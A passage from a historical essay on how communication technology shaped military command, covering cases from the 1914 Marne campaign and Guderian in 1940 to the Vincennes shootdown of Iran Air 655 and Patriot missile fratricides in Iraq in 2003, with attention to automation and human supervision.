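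On the morning of 8 September, Moltke had heard nothing from the First or Second Army for two days. He sent Richard Hentsch, the lieutenant colonel who headed his intelligence section, to visit five armies by car. In *The Marne, 1914*, Herwig reconstructs the journey from staff officers' diaries. Moltke put nothing in writing, and neither man made notes of their last conversation. Hentsch told a companion that he regretted having no written orders and feared he would become the scapegoat.

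Hentsch first visited the three armies that were in less trouble, and telephoned headquarters in Luxembourg from one of them to say there was no urgency. He reached Bülow that evening. Bülow said that his army could not deliver the final blow, and blamed Kluck for leaving his flank open. Hentsch answered that First Army would have to withdraw and that he had full authority to order it. He then radioed Moltke that Second Army's situation was "serious, but not desperate", and stayed the night.

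Hentsch left at six the next morning. First Army's headquarters was less than 60 kilometres away in a straight line, but the drive took more than five hours because the roads were full of frightened troops and wagons, and nervous German soldiers fired at his car. Meanwhile an airman told Bülow that five enemy columns were heading for the gap, and at 9.02 Bülow informed his neighbours that Second Army was retreating.

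At First Army, Hentsch dealt with Hermann von Kuhl, the chief of staff. Kluck was a few hundred metres away, but neither man sent for him. Kuhl objected that his right wing was about to turn the French flank. Hentsch replied that Second Army was burnt to "cinders", cited his authority, and drew First Army's line of retreat on Kuhl's map in charcoal. In Luxembourg that day, the Kaiser rejected Moltke's proposal for a general withdrawal. One of his generals noted that the argument was pointless because they had no way to reach Kluck.

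Hentsch asked for an inquiry, and in 1917 it cleared him. According to its finding, which Edmonds prints in full, Moltke had told Hentsch to bring back a clear picture and, if a retreat had already begun on the right wing, to direct it so as to close the gap. Bülow had independently decided to retreat, so this condition was met. Hentsch claimed broader authority in his own report, writing that Moltke had charged him to order the whole army back if necessary and had expressly given him full powers. Moltke's head of operations, Gerhard Tappen, remembered a discussion that stressed holding on and avoiding any retreat. Herwig thinks Moltke most likely let Hentsch start a withdrawal if First Army's position required it, while *The Reverse Side of Auftragstaktik part 4*, an essay on German command in 1914, concludes that the extent of Hentsch's authority is still unclear.

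The inquiry held Bülow responsible for starting the retreat, and Herwig agrees. But Bülow decided only after Hentsch had told him that First Army could not hold, and Hentsch then used Bülow's decision to overcome Kuhl's objections. Each army's retreat helped to justify the other's, and no one in Luxembourg could compare the two armies' reports in time. Historians also disagree about whether the retreat was necessary. Edmonds, a British general, believed it saved the Germans from a worse disaster. Herwig argues that the enemy had made no major breakthrough and that both armies should have held on.

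Poor radio explains only part of this, because even the Germans' limited equipment could have carried more messages than their commanders chose to send. Four trains of Bülow's telephone troops sat idle, studying manuals, while he had no line to Kluck. Neither Bülow nor Kuhl sent an aircraft to the other. Moltke could have gone forward himself, as the French commander, Joseph Joffre, did. On 29 August, Joffre drove about 190 kilometres to the headquarters of General Lanrezac, who had refused an order to attack. Joffre was ready to dismiss him on the spot if he refused again. HistoryNet describes Joffre's many telephone calls and personal orders to his army commanders, and treats Moltke's distance from his armies as a choice. Staying in contact was easier for Joffre, because his armies were falling back along French telephone lines and railways while Moltke's were marching away from German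 ones.

### The telephone in the trenches

After the armies dug in, they could lay as much wire as they liked. By July 1916 the French army on the Somme was using about 1,000 telephone operators and more than 12,000 miles of wire. A general's telephone exchange connected him to his artillery, his reserves, his superiors and his neighbours. If he walked forward to see the fighting, he lost contact with all of them. He also risked being killed, as three British divisional commanders were at the battle of Loos in 1915. Most generals therefore stayed by the telephone, several miles behind the front.

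The telephone worked well until an attack began. *Communication Technology* (Bruton, 2014) explains that heavy shelling easily broke the lines. Advancing troops unrolled new cable behind them across open ground, where shells soon cut it. After that, headquarters depended on runners, pigeons and signal lamps.

On the first morning of the Somme, 1 July 1916, the 36th (Ulster) Division broke into the German positions while the divisions on both sides of it failed. Its commander, Oliver Nugent, asked his corps headquarters at about half past eight whether he should hold back his reserve brigade. Corps told him to send it forward because the neighbouring troops were going to attack again. About forty minutes later, corps told him to hold it back after all. Nugent's staff tried to stop the brigade by telephone and runner, but it was already advancing and they were too late.

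The British and the Germans dealt with the broken lines differently. British headquarters planned attacks in more detail beforehand, with infantry following a curtain of shellfire that moved forward on a timetable. Troops who found an opening could seldom change the barrage to exploit it. From the winter of 1916, the Germans gave more authority to the battalion commander on the spot, who could direct reinforcements sent into his sector and order counterattacks without waiting for permission.

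Mike Bullock and Laurence Lyons argue that British commanders wasted an opportunity to solve the problem sooner with radio. In February 1916, a group of engineers under Major Charles Prince demonstrated a set that carried speech, and Bullock and Lyons think battalions could have had it within months. Hall replies that the army did develop Prince's work, but for aircraft, and that other wartime demands left British industry with very limited means to mass-produce the sets. Makers struggled to produce reliable valves, the glass tubes the new sets depended on, and skilled glass-blowers were so scarce that in 1918 the security service stopped four Dutch glass-blowers from leaving the country. The sets also interfered with each other and were easy to jam. One engineer recalled that his colleagues had to restrain the enthusiasm of senior commanders, who thought a telephone without wires would solve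 everything. Hall's case is stronger on timing, since even the tank, which the army wanted urgently, took fifteen months to get from demonstration to battle.

The tank made the need for radio obvious. Frank Mitchell, a British tank officer whom Hall quotes in *The Development of Tank Communications*, complained of a "total lack of any means of communication with other tanks" once the doors and flaps were shut. At Le Hamel in July 1918, the Allies used radio to coordinate tanks, infantry, guns and aircraft, according to 1914-1918-Online. But most tank crews still could not talk to one another when the war ended.

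### Guderian in France, May 1940

Heinz Guderian ran a radio station with the German cavalry during the Marne campaign. In the 1930s he helped create the German tank divisions and insisted that their tanks and command vehicles carry radios. In May 1940 he led a corps of three tank divisions through the wooded hills of the Ardennes to the river Meuse at Sedan, and then to the English Channel.

The popular account of this campaign is broadly right about the difference between the two armies but exaggerates the gap in their radio equipment. An article on military AI in Breaking Defense gives this account, saying that the Germans won because their commanders decided faster, thanks to a more flexible doctrine and a radio in every vehicle, while most French tank commanders had to use signal flags. Many of the lighter German tanks had only a receiver, so their crews could hear orders but not answer.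 Most French light tanks had no radio, but many of the heavier ones did.

The biggest difference radio made for Guderian was that he could command from the front. He travelled in an armoured half-track with radio operators and an Enigma cipher machine, while his chief of staff ran the main headquarters behind him. A general who went forward in 1916 lost control of his corps, but Guderian could still give his corps orders. He needed to be at the front because, as Builder and colleagues point out, his mixture of wire, short-range radio and runners could not get news of opportunities to the rear quickly enough for him to use them from there.

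He also relied heavily on preparation. His corps had rehearsed for nearly five months, including river crossings at places that resembled the Meuse. On the morning of 13 May he visited his division commanders to explain his aims in person. He had no time to write full orders for the crossing, so, by his own account, his staff took the orders from a war game, changed the date and times, and issued them. That afternoon the boats for one regiment arrived without operators. The infantry paddled across themselves because their commander, Hermann Balck, had trained them to handle such boats, and radio messages could not have replaced that training.

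Guderian then used his freedom to go further than his superiors wanted. Ewald von Kleist, who commanded the group of tank corps, ordered him to stop and secure the bridgehead. Guderian argued with him by telephone and won permission to keep advancing for another 24 hours. On 17 May Kleist stopped him again, and Guderian asked to be relieved. A more senior general settled the quarrel by allowing a "reconnaissance in force", provided corps headquarters stayed where it was. Guderian left his headquarters in place and advanced with most of his corps. In his memoirs he says he had a telephone wire laid from his forward post to his main headquarters so that he would not have to send orders by radio, which the high command's own listening service could overhear. On 20 May his troops reached the Channel coast near Abbeville.

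Kleist had the formal authority to stop Guderian. But Guderian was at the front and knew there was little opposition ahead, while Kleist and his superiors could see only a long, exposed flank on a map. Guderian got his way partly by choosing what they heard. Radio had let him command from the front, but it would also have let his superiors supervise him, so he went back to wire.

French command was much slower. The commander-in-chief, Maurice Gamelin, had no radio at his headquarters, a castle at Vincennes, outside Paris. He worked by telephone and messenger, and often drove to see the general who ran the main front. French officers had trained for what they called methodical battle, in which headquarters controlled the artillery and infantry closely and the troops advanced in stages. Commanders could fight that way with only telephones, as long as they had time. The French expected the Germans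 to need several days, perhaps a week, to prepare to cross the Meuse. Builder and colleagues note that the eleven divisions Gamelin sent to the sector were due to arrive between 14 and 21 May.

On the evening of 13 May, a false report of German tanks caused a panic behind the French 55th Division at Sedan. The division's headquarters moved and lost many of its telephone links. Its commander, General Lafontaine, spent much of the night trying to get clear orders from his corps for a counterattack with tanks and infantry. The counterattack began at about half past seven the next morning. By then German engineers had built a bridge, and German tanks arrived in time to defeat the attack.

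Historians disagree about how much radio contributed to the German victory. Gamelin later said that the Germans were organised to operate quickly, "as tanks, aircraft, and wireless permitted them to do". Those who emphasise radio can add that a tank division without it could hardly have changed direction in the middle of an advance. Others put more weight on doctrine and training, as Builder and his co-authors do, or on French mistakes. Gamelin had sent his best mobile reserve towards the Netherlands, and few French generals expected the main attack through the Ardennes, so the Germans had a large advantage that did not depend on radio. Radio probably mattered most after the Germans crossed the Meuse, when speed turned a breakthrough into a collapse, but it does not explain why the French were weak at Sedan.

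### Hitler and the same army, 1941–45

During the Second World War, Hitler took more and more decisions away from German army officers, even though the army had more and better radios each year and its manuals still called for officers to act on their own judgement. This suggests that radio by itself did not push authority down to the front.

On 24 May 1940, four days after Guderian reached the coast, Hitler visited the army group headquarters at Charleville and confirmed an order to halt the tanks short of Dunkirk. Guderian obeyed. The halt lasted about two days and helped the British organise their evacuation.

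The change became permanent outside Moscow in December 1941. When a Soviet offensive threw the Germans back, Hitler ordered the troops to stand fast and made himself commander-in-chief of the army. Guderian, who now led a tank army, flew almost 1,000 kilometres to Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia to argue for a withdrawal. Hitler refused. Guderian pulled some of his troops back anyway, and Hitler dismissed him on 26 December. In 1940 his superiors had tolerated similar disobedience because he was advancing and winning.

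In November 1942, long-distance control failed twice in different ways. Erwin Rommel had begun to withdraw from El Alamein in Egypt when, early in the afternoon of 3 November, he received an order from Hitler to stand fast and offer his troops only victory or death. Hitler was responding to a situation report from the previous day. Rommel stopped the withdrawal, lost about a day, and retreated without permission after the British broke through. Later that month, Soviet forces surrounded the German Sixth Army at Stalingrad. Its commander, Friedrich Paulus, radioed on the night of 23 November to ask for freedom of action. The next morning, Hitler ordered him to stay and rely on supplies by air. This time the link was fast enough for the commander to explain his position and get an answer overnight, and Paulus obeyed. The air force never delivered enough supplies, and about 91,000 survivors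 surrendered in early 1943.

Hitler set out his method most clearly in an order of 21 January 1945, after his troops had given up Warsaw against his wishes. Every commander down to division level had to report to him any planned withdrawal, any movement of operational importance, and most planned attacks, early enough for a counter-order to reach the front in time. Commanders also had to keep their communications open under all circumstances. Guderian, by then acting chief of the army's general staff, had to pass on orders of this kind.

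Hitler's interventions were sometimes defensible. Some historians think his stand-fast order in 1941 prevented a rout, because exhausted troops retreating through snow would have lost their heavy weapons. Others think it wasted men in places they could not hold. Most of the generals who blamed him in their memoirs had their own failures to explain, and some had evaded his orders by retreating first and reporting it afterwards.

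German command with radio was decentralised under Guderian in 1940 but centralised under Hitler after 1941. This contrast is the strongest evidence in either war against the idea that technology alone sets the direction of authority. The comparison is imperfect because tank radios reached only a few kilometres, while Hitler's control depended mostly on long-distance telephones, teleprinters and powerful radio stations. But the high command had such links in 1940 too. The differences after 1941 were that the army was losing, Hitler no longer trusted his generals, and he had removed the people who could refuse him.

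### Convoy PQ 17, July 1942

Wires could not reach moving ships, so what a distant headquarters could do at sea depended on radio. The British Admiralty could give orders directly to ships as well as to their admirals, and it also received intelligence that the ships did not have. During the First World War its codebreakers, known as Room 40, worked from a captured German naval codebook. On 31 May 1916 an officer from the operations staff asked them where the German flagship's call sign was, and they correctly answered that it was in harbour. They could have told him that the German admiral left that call sign behind when he went to sea, but he did not ask what their answer meant. The Admiralty told its fleet commander, John Jellicoe, that the main German fleet was still in port, and he met that fleet off Jutland the same evening.

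A larger failure of the same kind came in 1942. Convoy PQ 17 left Iceland on 27 June with 35 merchant ships, carrying tanks, aircraft and other supplies to the Soviet Union. Destroyers and smaller ships under Commander Jack Broome escorted it closely, and four cruisers under Rear Admiral Louis Hamilton sailed nearby. The British most feared the battleship *Tirpitz*, which could outgun all of these warships. On 3 July, British aircraft found that the ship had left its usual anchorage in Norway.

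By the evening of 4 July, codebreakers had established that *Tirpitz* had reached Altenfjord, in the far north of Norway, that morning. Norman Denning, the intelligence officer who followed German surface ships, believed that it was still there. The Germans had not warned their submarines to avoid attacking German ships, and the radio traffic that usually accompanied a departure was missing. Another decrypted message told the submarines that no German surface ships were in their area. But all this evidence was either a lack of messages or hours old. Admiral Dudley Pound, the professional head of the navy, asked Denning whether he could assure him that *Tirpitz* was still in Altenfjord. Denning could not, and he expected to get proof only after the ship had sailed.

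Pound calculated that if *Tirpitz* had already left, it could reach the convoy in the early hours of the next morning. He decided to scatter the merchant ships. At 9.11 p.m. the Admiralty ordered the cruisers to withdraw westwards at high speed. At 9.23 it told the convoy to disperse because of the threat from surface ships. At 9.36 it sent a correction: "Convoy is to scatter." Dispersing would have left the ships heading for port in loose company, while scattering sent each one on a different course.

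The correction was technical, but Broome and Hamilton took three urgent signals in quick succession to mean that *Tirpitz* was about to appear. Broome's destroyers joined the cruisers, expecting a battle, and both groups steamed away from the convoy. No German battleship came. Scattering makes sense against a battleship, which can chase only a few ships at a time, but it is about the worst defence against aircraft and submarines because it leaves every ship alone. The Germans sank 24 of the 35 merchant ships, 21 of them after the order to scatter, and 153 merchant seamen died.

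Central control also caused trouble for the Germans. Hitler would not let *Tirpitz* attack until the air force had found and neutralized the British aircraft carriers. The ship stayed in Altenfjord until around midday on 5 July, more than twelve hours after the convoy had scattered. The German naval command called it back that evening because aircraft and submarines were already attacking the convoy's ships.

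Pound's defenders point out that he was responsible for the convoy, that nobody could prove *Tirpitz* was still in port, and that it might have destroyed both the convoy and Hamilton's cruisers. His critics accept the danger but argue that he should have told the admirals at sea what he knew and let them decide. The critics seem to have the better argument, because Hamilton and Broome could see the weather, the convoy and the air attacks, but did not have Denning's assessment. They received Pound's conclusion without his doubts, so it seemed much more certain to them than it had to him. The Admiralty could not easily explain everything while protecting the codebreaking secret, but it could have said that it had no evidence *Tirpitz* had sailed.

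The American navy had handled a similar problem better a month before. At the battle of Midway in June 1942, Admiral Chester Nimitz was in Hawaii and, like Pound, knew more from codebreaking than his officers at sea. He could broadcast to his aircraft carriers, but they could not safely reply. According to Builder and colleagues, before the fleet sailed he had set out his view of the Japanese plan in a detailed written order, with 86 copies. During the battle, an airman mistook the Japanese invasion force for the main fleet, and Nimitz sent a correction. His admirals had already recognised the mistake because they knew the plan. Nimitz did have the advantage of receiving his intelligence weeks ahead, while Pound's arrived on the evening he had to decide.

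### Dönitz and the U-boats

Karl Dönitz, who commanded the German submarines, or U-boats, used radio to centralise the search for convoys but delegated the attack to his captains. A surfaced U-boat sits low in the water, so its lookouts could see only a few miles, and one boat had little chance of finding a convoy in the Atlantic. From his headquarters, which for much of the early war was near Lorient in western France, Dönitz spread a group of boats in a long line across the convoy's expected route. The first captain to see the convoy reported its position and course, then followed it and sent signals that the other boats could home in on. Dönitz ordered the rest of the group to gather. Once they were in contact, each captain chose when and how to attack, usually at night and on the surface.

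Radio made these "wolf packs" possible. In October 1940 they sank 20 of the 35 ships in convoy SC 7 and, the next night, 12 ships from convoy HX 79, without losing a U-boat. Dönitz divided decisions between himself and his captains according to who knew more. He knew more than any of them about where ships were, while they knew more about the weather, the escorts and the state of their own boats.

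His method depended on captains reporting to him, and every report gave the enemy a signal to find. Shore stations around the Atlantic took bearings on the transmissions. The Germans shortened their messages to a few seconds, which they thought was too brief for direction-finding. But in 1941 the British began fitting escorts with automatic direction-finders that could catch even these short signals. When the first U-boat reported a convoy, an escort could turn towards the boat and force it to dive, and the rest of the pack might then lose contact with the convoy.

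The British could often read the messages as well. After they captured cipher material from German ships, including U-110 in May 1941, codebreakers at Bletchley Park could read much of the U-boats' Enigma traffic quickly enough to steer convoys around the waiting lines. In February 1942 the Germans added a fourth rotor to the U-boats' cipher machines, and the British lost access for about ten months. Dönitz had suspected that something was wrong, but German investigators told him several times that Enigma was secure, and he attributed most of his losses to other causes, especially radar.

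The British had the same weakness. For much of 1942 and the first half of 1943, German codebreakers read a cipher that the Allies used for convoys, and Dönitz sometimes moved his U-boats in response to the Admiralty's routing instructions. Each headquarters was trying to direct its ships from a distance, and the enemy was reading some of what it sent them.

The U-boat campaign collapsed in May 1943. Dönitz lost 41 boats that month, and on the 24th he withdrew most of the others from the North Atlantic. Some historians give codebreaking much of the credit for the Allied victory at sea. Others give more credit to long-range aircraft, radar, better-trained escorts and the huge output of American shipyards, and point out that the Allies also did well during some of the months when they could not read Enigma. The codebreakers contributed most when they kept convoys away from U-boats, and this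 contribution is hard to measure because it prevented battles from taking place.

Dönitz could have ordered his captains to keep radio silence, which would have made them safer. But they would have found far fewer convoys, and he would have known little about where his boats were or which had sunk.

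## Computers in air defence: from Fighter Command to SAGE, Aegis and Patriot

Air defence crews have minutes to act, and against some missiles less than one, whereas Dönitz's captains could follow a convoy for days before attacking it. This is the main reason air defence was where armed forces first gave machines parts of the decision to use force. People or machines must detect an aircraft, identify it as friendly or hostile, assign a weapon to it, and fire. Machines took over detection and tracking fairly smoothly, but mistakes in identification led to the worst accidents.

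### RAF Fighter Command, 1940

In the Battle of Britain, a chain of coastal radar stations could detect high-flying aircraft roughly 100 miles away. The stations faced out to sea, so once a raid crossed the coast, members of the Observer Corps, mostly volunteers, tracked it by eye and ear and reported by telephone.

Fighter Command identified aircraft in the filter room at its headquarters, Bentley Priory, north-west of London. Neighbouring radar stations often reported the same aircraft in slightly different places. The filter room staff reconciled the reports, estimated the size of the raid and compared the raid with what they knew of British flights. Some British aircraft also carried an early "identification friend or foe" (IFF) set, which answered a radar pulse with a signal that marked the aircraft as friendly. Staff then read the agreed track by telephone to operations rooms further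 down the chain, where others plotted it with counters on map tables. Everyone from the commander-in-chief, Hugh Dowding, to a local controller worked from roughly the same picture.

Dowding collected the information centrally but delegated the fighting. He had divided the country into groups, and each group's controllers decided which squadrons to send against which raid. Each group was divided into sectors, whose controllers ordered the squadrons into the air and guided them by radio towards a good position above the enemy. When the formation leader saw the bombers he called "Tally-ho", and from then on the pilots decided how to attack and when to fire. A squadron needed about a quarter of an hour to climb to 20,000 feet, so a controller who waited for Dowding's approval would often have sent it too late.

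Machines made very few of the decisions. During the war the radar stations received an electrical calculator, nicknamed the "fruit machine", which turned raw readings into a map position and a height. People made every other judgment, and they could be badly wrong. On 6 September 1939, three days into the war, controllers mistook British aircraft for a German raid and sent up fighters to intercept it. Spitfires shot down two Hurricanes and killed one of the pilots.

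Delegation also left a dispute between two group commanders unresolved. Keith Park, whose group defended south-east England, sent up squadrons singly or in pairs to meet raids early. Trafford Leigh-Mallory, who commanded the group to the north, preferred to assemble several squadrons into a "big wing", and Park complained that these wings arrived too late to protect his airfields. Dowding had the formal authority to settle the dispute but mostly did not intervene. Even so, his system let a small force meet most large raids without keeping fighters constantly in the air.

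### SAGE, 1958

After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, the United States expected to face jet bombers that were faster than the bombers of 1940 and could each destroy a city. Staff with telephones and map tables could not keep up with many such aircraft at once. The United States therefore built the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), a network of computers that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology designed around radar. The first direction centre opened in New Jersey in July 1958, and about two dozen eventually operated across the United States and Canada. Each had two very large computers, one of them on standby.

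The SAGE computers automated much of the work of Dowding's filter room. Radar stations sent their readings over telephone lines as digital data, and the computers combined them into tracks and compared these with the flight plans that airlines and pilots had filed. When a track matched no plan, an operator selected it on a screen with a light gun and had a few minutes to identify it. If he could not, an officer could send fighters to look.

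To assign a weapon, the SAGE computer worked out which interceptors could reach the target and on what course, and an officer called a weapons director chose among them. The computer could then steer a fighter such as the F-106 by sending radio instructions to its autopilot. The pilot could take back the controls and still decided whether to fire, but the computer on the ground now largely determined how the fighter approached the enemy, a decision the formation leader had made in 1940. Officers at the centre also decided whether to launch the Bomarc, an unmanned missile that SAGE could guide until the missile's own radar took over close to the target.

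Soviet bombers never attacked, so SAGE was never used in war. The closest it came to a test was a series of exercises called Sky Shield, between 1960 and 1962, for which the American and Canadian governments grounded civil aircraft for hours while bombers flew mock attacks. Results that stayed secret for decades suggested that most of the bombers would have got through. SAGE also could not stop intercontinental missiles, which the Soviet Union had tested the year before the first centre opened. Reynolds (2022), in *Seeing, Knowing, and Deciding*, traces the American military's recurring hopes for computerised command back at least as far as SAGE. If so, those hopes date back to a system that showed a computer could run an air defence network in peacetime but did not show that it could win an air battle.

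### What Aegis recorded on 3 July 1988

Aegis is the US Navy's system of radar, computers, displays and missiles for defending ships. Its radar detects and tracks many aircraft at once, and its computers can match weapons to targets and, in some settings, fire the weapons. After the *Vincennes* disaster, William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, stressed that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to tell what type of aircraft it was tracking. The cruiser's crew identified the target, and its captain, Will Rogers, turned the firing key.

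The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. Ding notes in *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software design contributes to military accidents, that it was inside Iranian territorial waters. The best evidence for what happened on board is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. His team had the ship's data tapes, so they could compare Aegis's second-by-second record with what the crew remembered.

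At 06:47 GMT, 27 minutes late, an Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport the Iranian air force also used. The ship's radar detected it at a range of 47 nautical miles, and an operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy". Everyone in the command centre knew that Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence had warned of an attack over the Fourth of July weekend. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had hit the American frigate *Stark* by mistake.

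About three minutes later, the identification supervisor announced a possible F-14 after reading a military IFF code on a separate device at his console. The device received signals only from the distance he had set and did not follow the aircraft as it moved. He had left it pointing at Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. Fogarty concluded that it had probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground there, with the help of unusual atmospheric conditions. The main Aegis computer never linked a military code to the airliner, but another crew member now labelled it "F-14" on the large screen in front of the captain.

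Rogers told the task force commander, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, that he intended to fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. Less agreed but told him to warn the aircraft first. Less had no working real-time data link to the ship, so he gave his approval without being able to check the identification himself. The crew broadcast repeated warnings, but the airliner's pilots were busy with their climb and with air traffic control, and probably were not listening to the emergency frequency.

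Some people doubted the identification. One officer on the *Vincennes* jumped up and said the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. On the frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles away, two men judged it to be an airliner. They believed they had told an officer, who did not remember hearing it. The captain of the *Sides* decided the aircraft was no threat to his ship and turned his attention elsewhere.

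At 20 miles Rogers held his fire, partly because nobody had detected a fighter's radar. In the last minute the crew's picture of the aircraft moved further from the one in the computer:

| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported or believed |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing all the way, 12,950 feet at launch | Descending; 7,800 feet in the ship's later report |
| Speed | About 370 to 385 knots | 445 knots |
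| IFF | A code used by civil aircraft, throughout | A military code that matched Iranian F-14s |
| Path | Inside a 20-mile-wide air corridor, just over three miles from its centre line | Off the usual airline path and moving into an attack position |

Rogers fired two missiles at 06:54. They hit the airliner eight miles from the ship and killed all 290 people on board. The figure of 7,800 feet did appear on the tapes, but only 33 seconds after the missiles struck, when the wreckage was falling.

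Seven minutes and eight seconds had passed since the radar detected the aircraft. Rogers had known about it for roughly three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire, and had spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats. One of his guns had jammed. To bring the other to bear, the ship had turned so sharply at 30 knots that books and equipment fell off the consoles.

### Why the crew misread correct data

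The crew had the aircraft's correct altitude throughout, but it was easy to miss because it appeared only as a number on a small display at each operator's console, not on the large screens Rogers was watching. Rogers also used "command by negation", under which subordinates act on their own judgment unless the captain overrules them. He relied on his senior air-warfare officer, who relied on a petty officer calling out over the internal voice circuit, and eventually shouting, that the aircraft was descending. General George Crist, the regional commander, pointed out that the air-warfare officer could have seen that the aircraft was climbing by glancing at the display in front of him. The officer explained that he had "no reason to doubt" what he was told.

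Fogarty's medical advisers thought the petty officer had experienced "scenario fulfillment", unconsciously changing the evidence to fit his belief that an F-14 was attacking. Fogarty also thought the petty officer might have read out the falling range and others might have heard it as altitude, or that he might have confused the two numbers. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the information in the computer.

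Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. Crowe thought it unlikely that one report had been decisive, because a captain would have had to treat an unidentified aircraft heading straight for his ship as hostile at any height. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crist's view fits Rogers's behaviour better. Rogers had already waited once when a sign of attack was missing, so a report that the aircraft was climbing might well have made him wait again. He could not have waited much longer, though, because his missiles needed a minimum distance to work.

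The mistake also spread up the chain of command. Crowe first told the public that the aircraft was diving between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, outside its normal air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Nobody in Washington could check the ship's account until analysts had read the tapes.

Ding objects that blaming the crew overlooks the people who designed the displays. In the mid-1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, argued for an indicator that would show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Jaffe, who had served on warships in Vietnam, remembered screaming at his boss about the indicator. RCA did not include one, so an operator had to remember an earlier altitude and compare it with the current one during a battle. Jaffe also recalled that the navy reviewed the software requirements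 in a single meeting that lasted a few hours.

*Machine Failing* describes a second possible design fault. The *Vincennes* first tracked the airliner as number 4474, and the system then changed this to 4131, the number the *Sides* was using. Aegis later gave 4474 to an American naval aircraft far away, so anyone who asked for the old number would have received that aircraft's data. Fogarty's timeline gives this theory some support. At 06:52 one operator called up 4474 for five seconds and got an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots, very close to the speed the crew later reported for the airliner. But the petty officer who called out the altitudes remembered the number changing well before then, so the reused number probably does not explain his error.

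The two explanations are compatible. The computer had the right altitude, but the crew failed to check it and had poor tools for doing so. Crowe himself recommended that the navy redesign the displays to separate vital information from the rest. Frank Carlucci, the Secretary of Defense, decided to discipline nobody. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* that he promised to change the displays and introduce psychological tests for Aegis operators.

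### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Trusting the computer more, which seemed to be a lesson of the *Vincennes*, can also lead to mistakes. The US Army had taught the crews of its Patriot missile batteries to trust the computer, which made errors in 2003.

Patriot's radar detects an object, and its software classifies it by the way it moves, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radar). The computer also works out how to intercept it. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot will not fire until an operator approves, while in automatic mode it will fire unless an operator stops it.

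In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes the origins of its automatic mode. One of the contractor's engineers told him that they had adapted its logic from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Anything Safeguard detected there would almost certainly have been an enemy warhead. Patriot had to work in lower, crowded airspace, where its rules worked badly in unusual cases. The army therefore initially instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. They began using it in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's Scud missiles arrived too fast for manual control. Hawley says that the apparent success made the army complacent. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning of the dangers, but the army went on to reduce the training and experience of its crews.

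Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, followed their rules for self-defence and fired, killing both airmen. Ivor Caplin, a British defence minister, told Parliament that the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had failed (Caplin, 2004). The battery was also in what FlightGlobal (2004) calls "autonomous mode", without its normal links to other units, because its communications equipment had not yet arrived. This left the decision to a small crew and its software, with nobody else to consult.

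Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot took it for an enemy battery and destroyed the radar, but hurt nobody.

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a chance to check before a battery fired. They left the batteries in automatic mode but had crews put the launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire until somebody made the launchers ready. On 2 April, radar interference created a false ballistic missile on the screens. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but a battery in automatic mode needed no further command and fired as soon as a launcher was available. There was no ballistic missile to hit, and the interceptor's own seeker guided it to a US Navy F/A-18 instead, killing the pilot.

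An army board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the missile after launch. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews in both shootdowns had done what the army trained them to do. Commanders had also placed the human check poorly. It controlled whether the launchers were ready, but the decision to fire remained with the software, and the officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.

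### What the investigators concluded about supervision

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that military identification friend or foe (IFF) systems had performed very poorly, as they had in many exercises, and that Patriot batteries received little information from other air defence systems. It also found that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days Iraq fired only nine ballistic missiles at the areas Patriot was defending, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions.

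Even rare errors are dangerous when a system makes so many observations. The board estimated that Patriot radars may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If the software made one dangerous mistake per million observations, it would be expected to make two in two million. A crew that had watched it classify aircraft correctly for weeks would have little reason to doubt its next classification.

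The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, supported by new displays, software and training. Hawley agreed that crews should question the system but doubted that they could do so reliably. Operators who only supervise a machine don't get the practice that comes from controlling each step, and they have to understand an emergency at once after long periods of watching nothing happen. A general described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." People are bad at staying alert under such conditions, and experiments on automation bias have found that they also tend to accept a machine's answer.

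To overrule Patriot, an operator also needed information that the system lacked, but often the only evidence available came from Patriot itself. Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automatic. American rules required "positive human control", but he found that developers often treated the requirement as met if somebody was sitting at the console. That person kept the formal authority to stop a launch, but real authority had passed to the software.

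Hawley wanted long, hands-on training with difficult cases, so that crews could learn when to trust the system. The army did start teaching operators to question Patriot's classifications, but by 2017 it had not lengthened their training much, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became experts. In tests, crews still made similar mistakes when events did not follow the script. *Machine Failing* puts more weight on the design process, which let soldiers try the equipment only when it was too late to change much. Better training would have been only a partial remedy, because it would not have repaired the IFF or removed the false missile tracks.

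### The case for automatic fire

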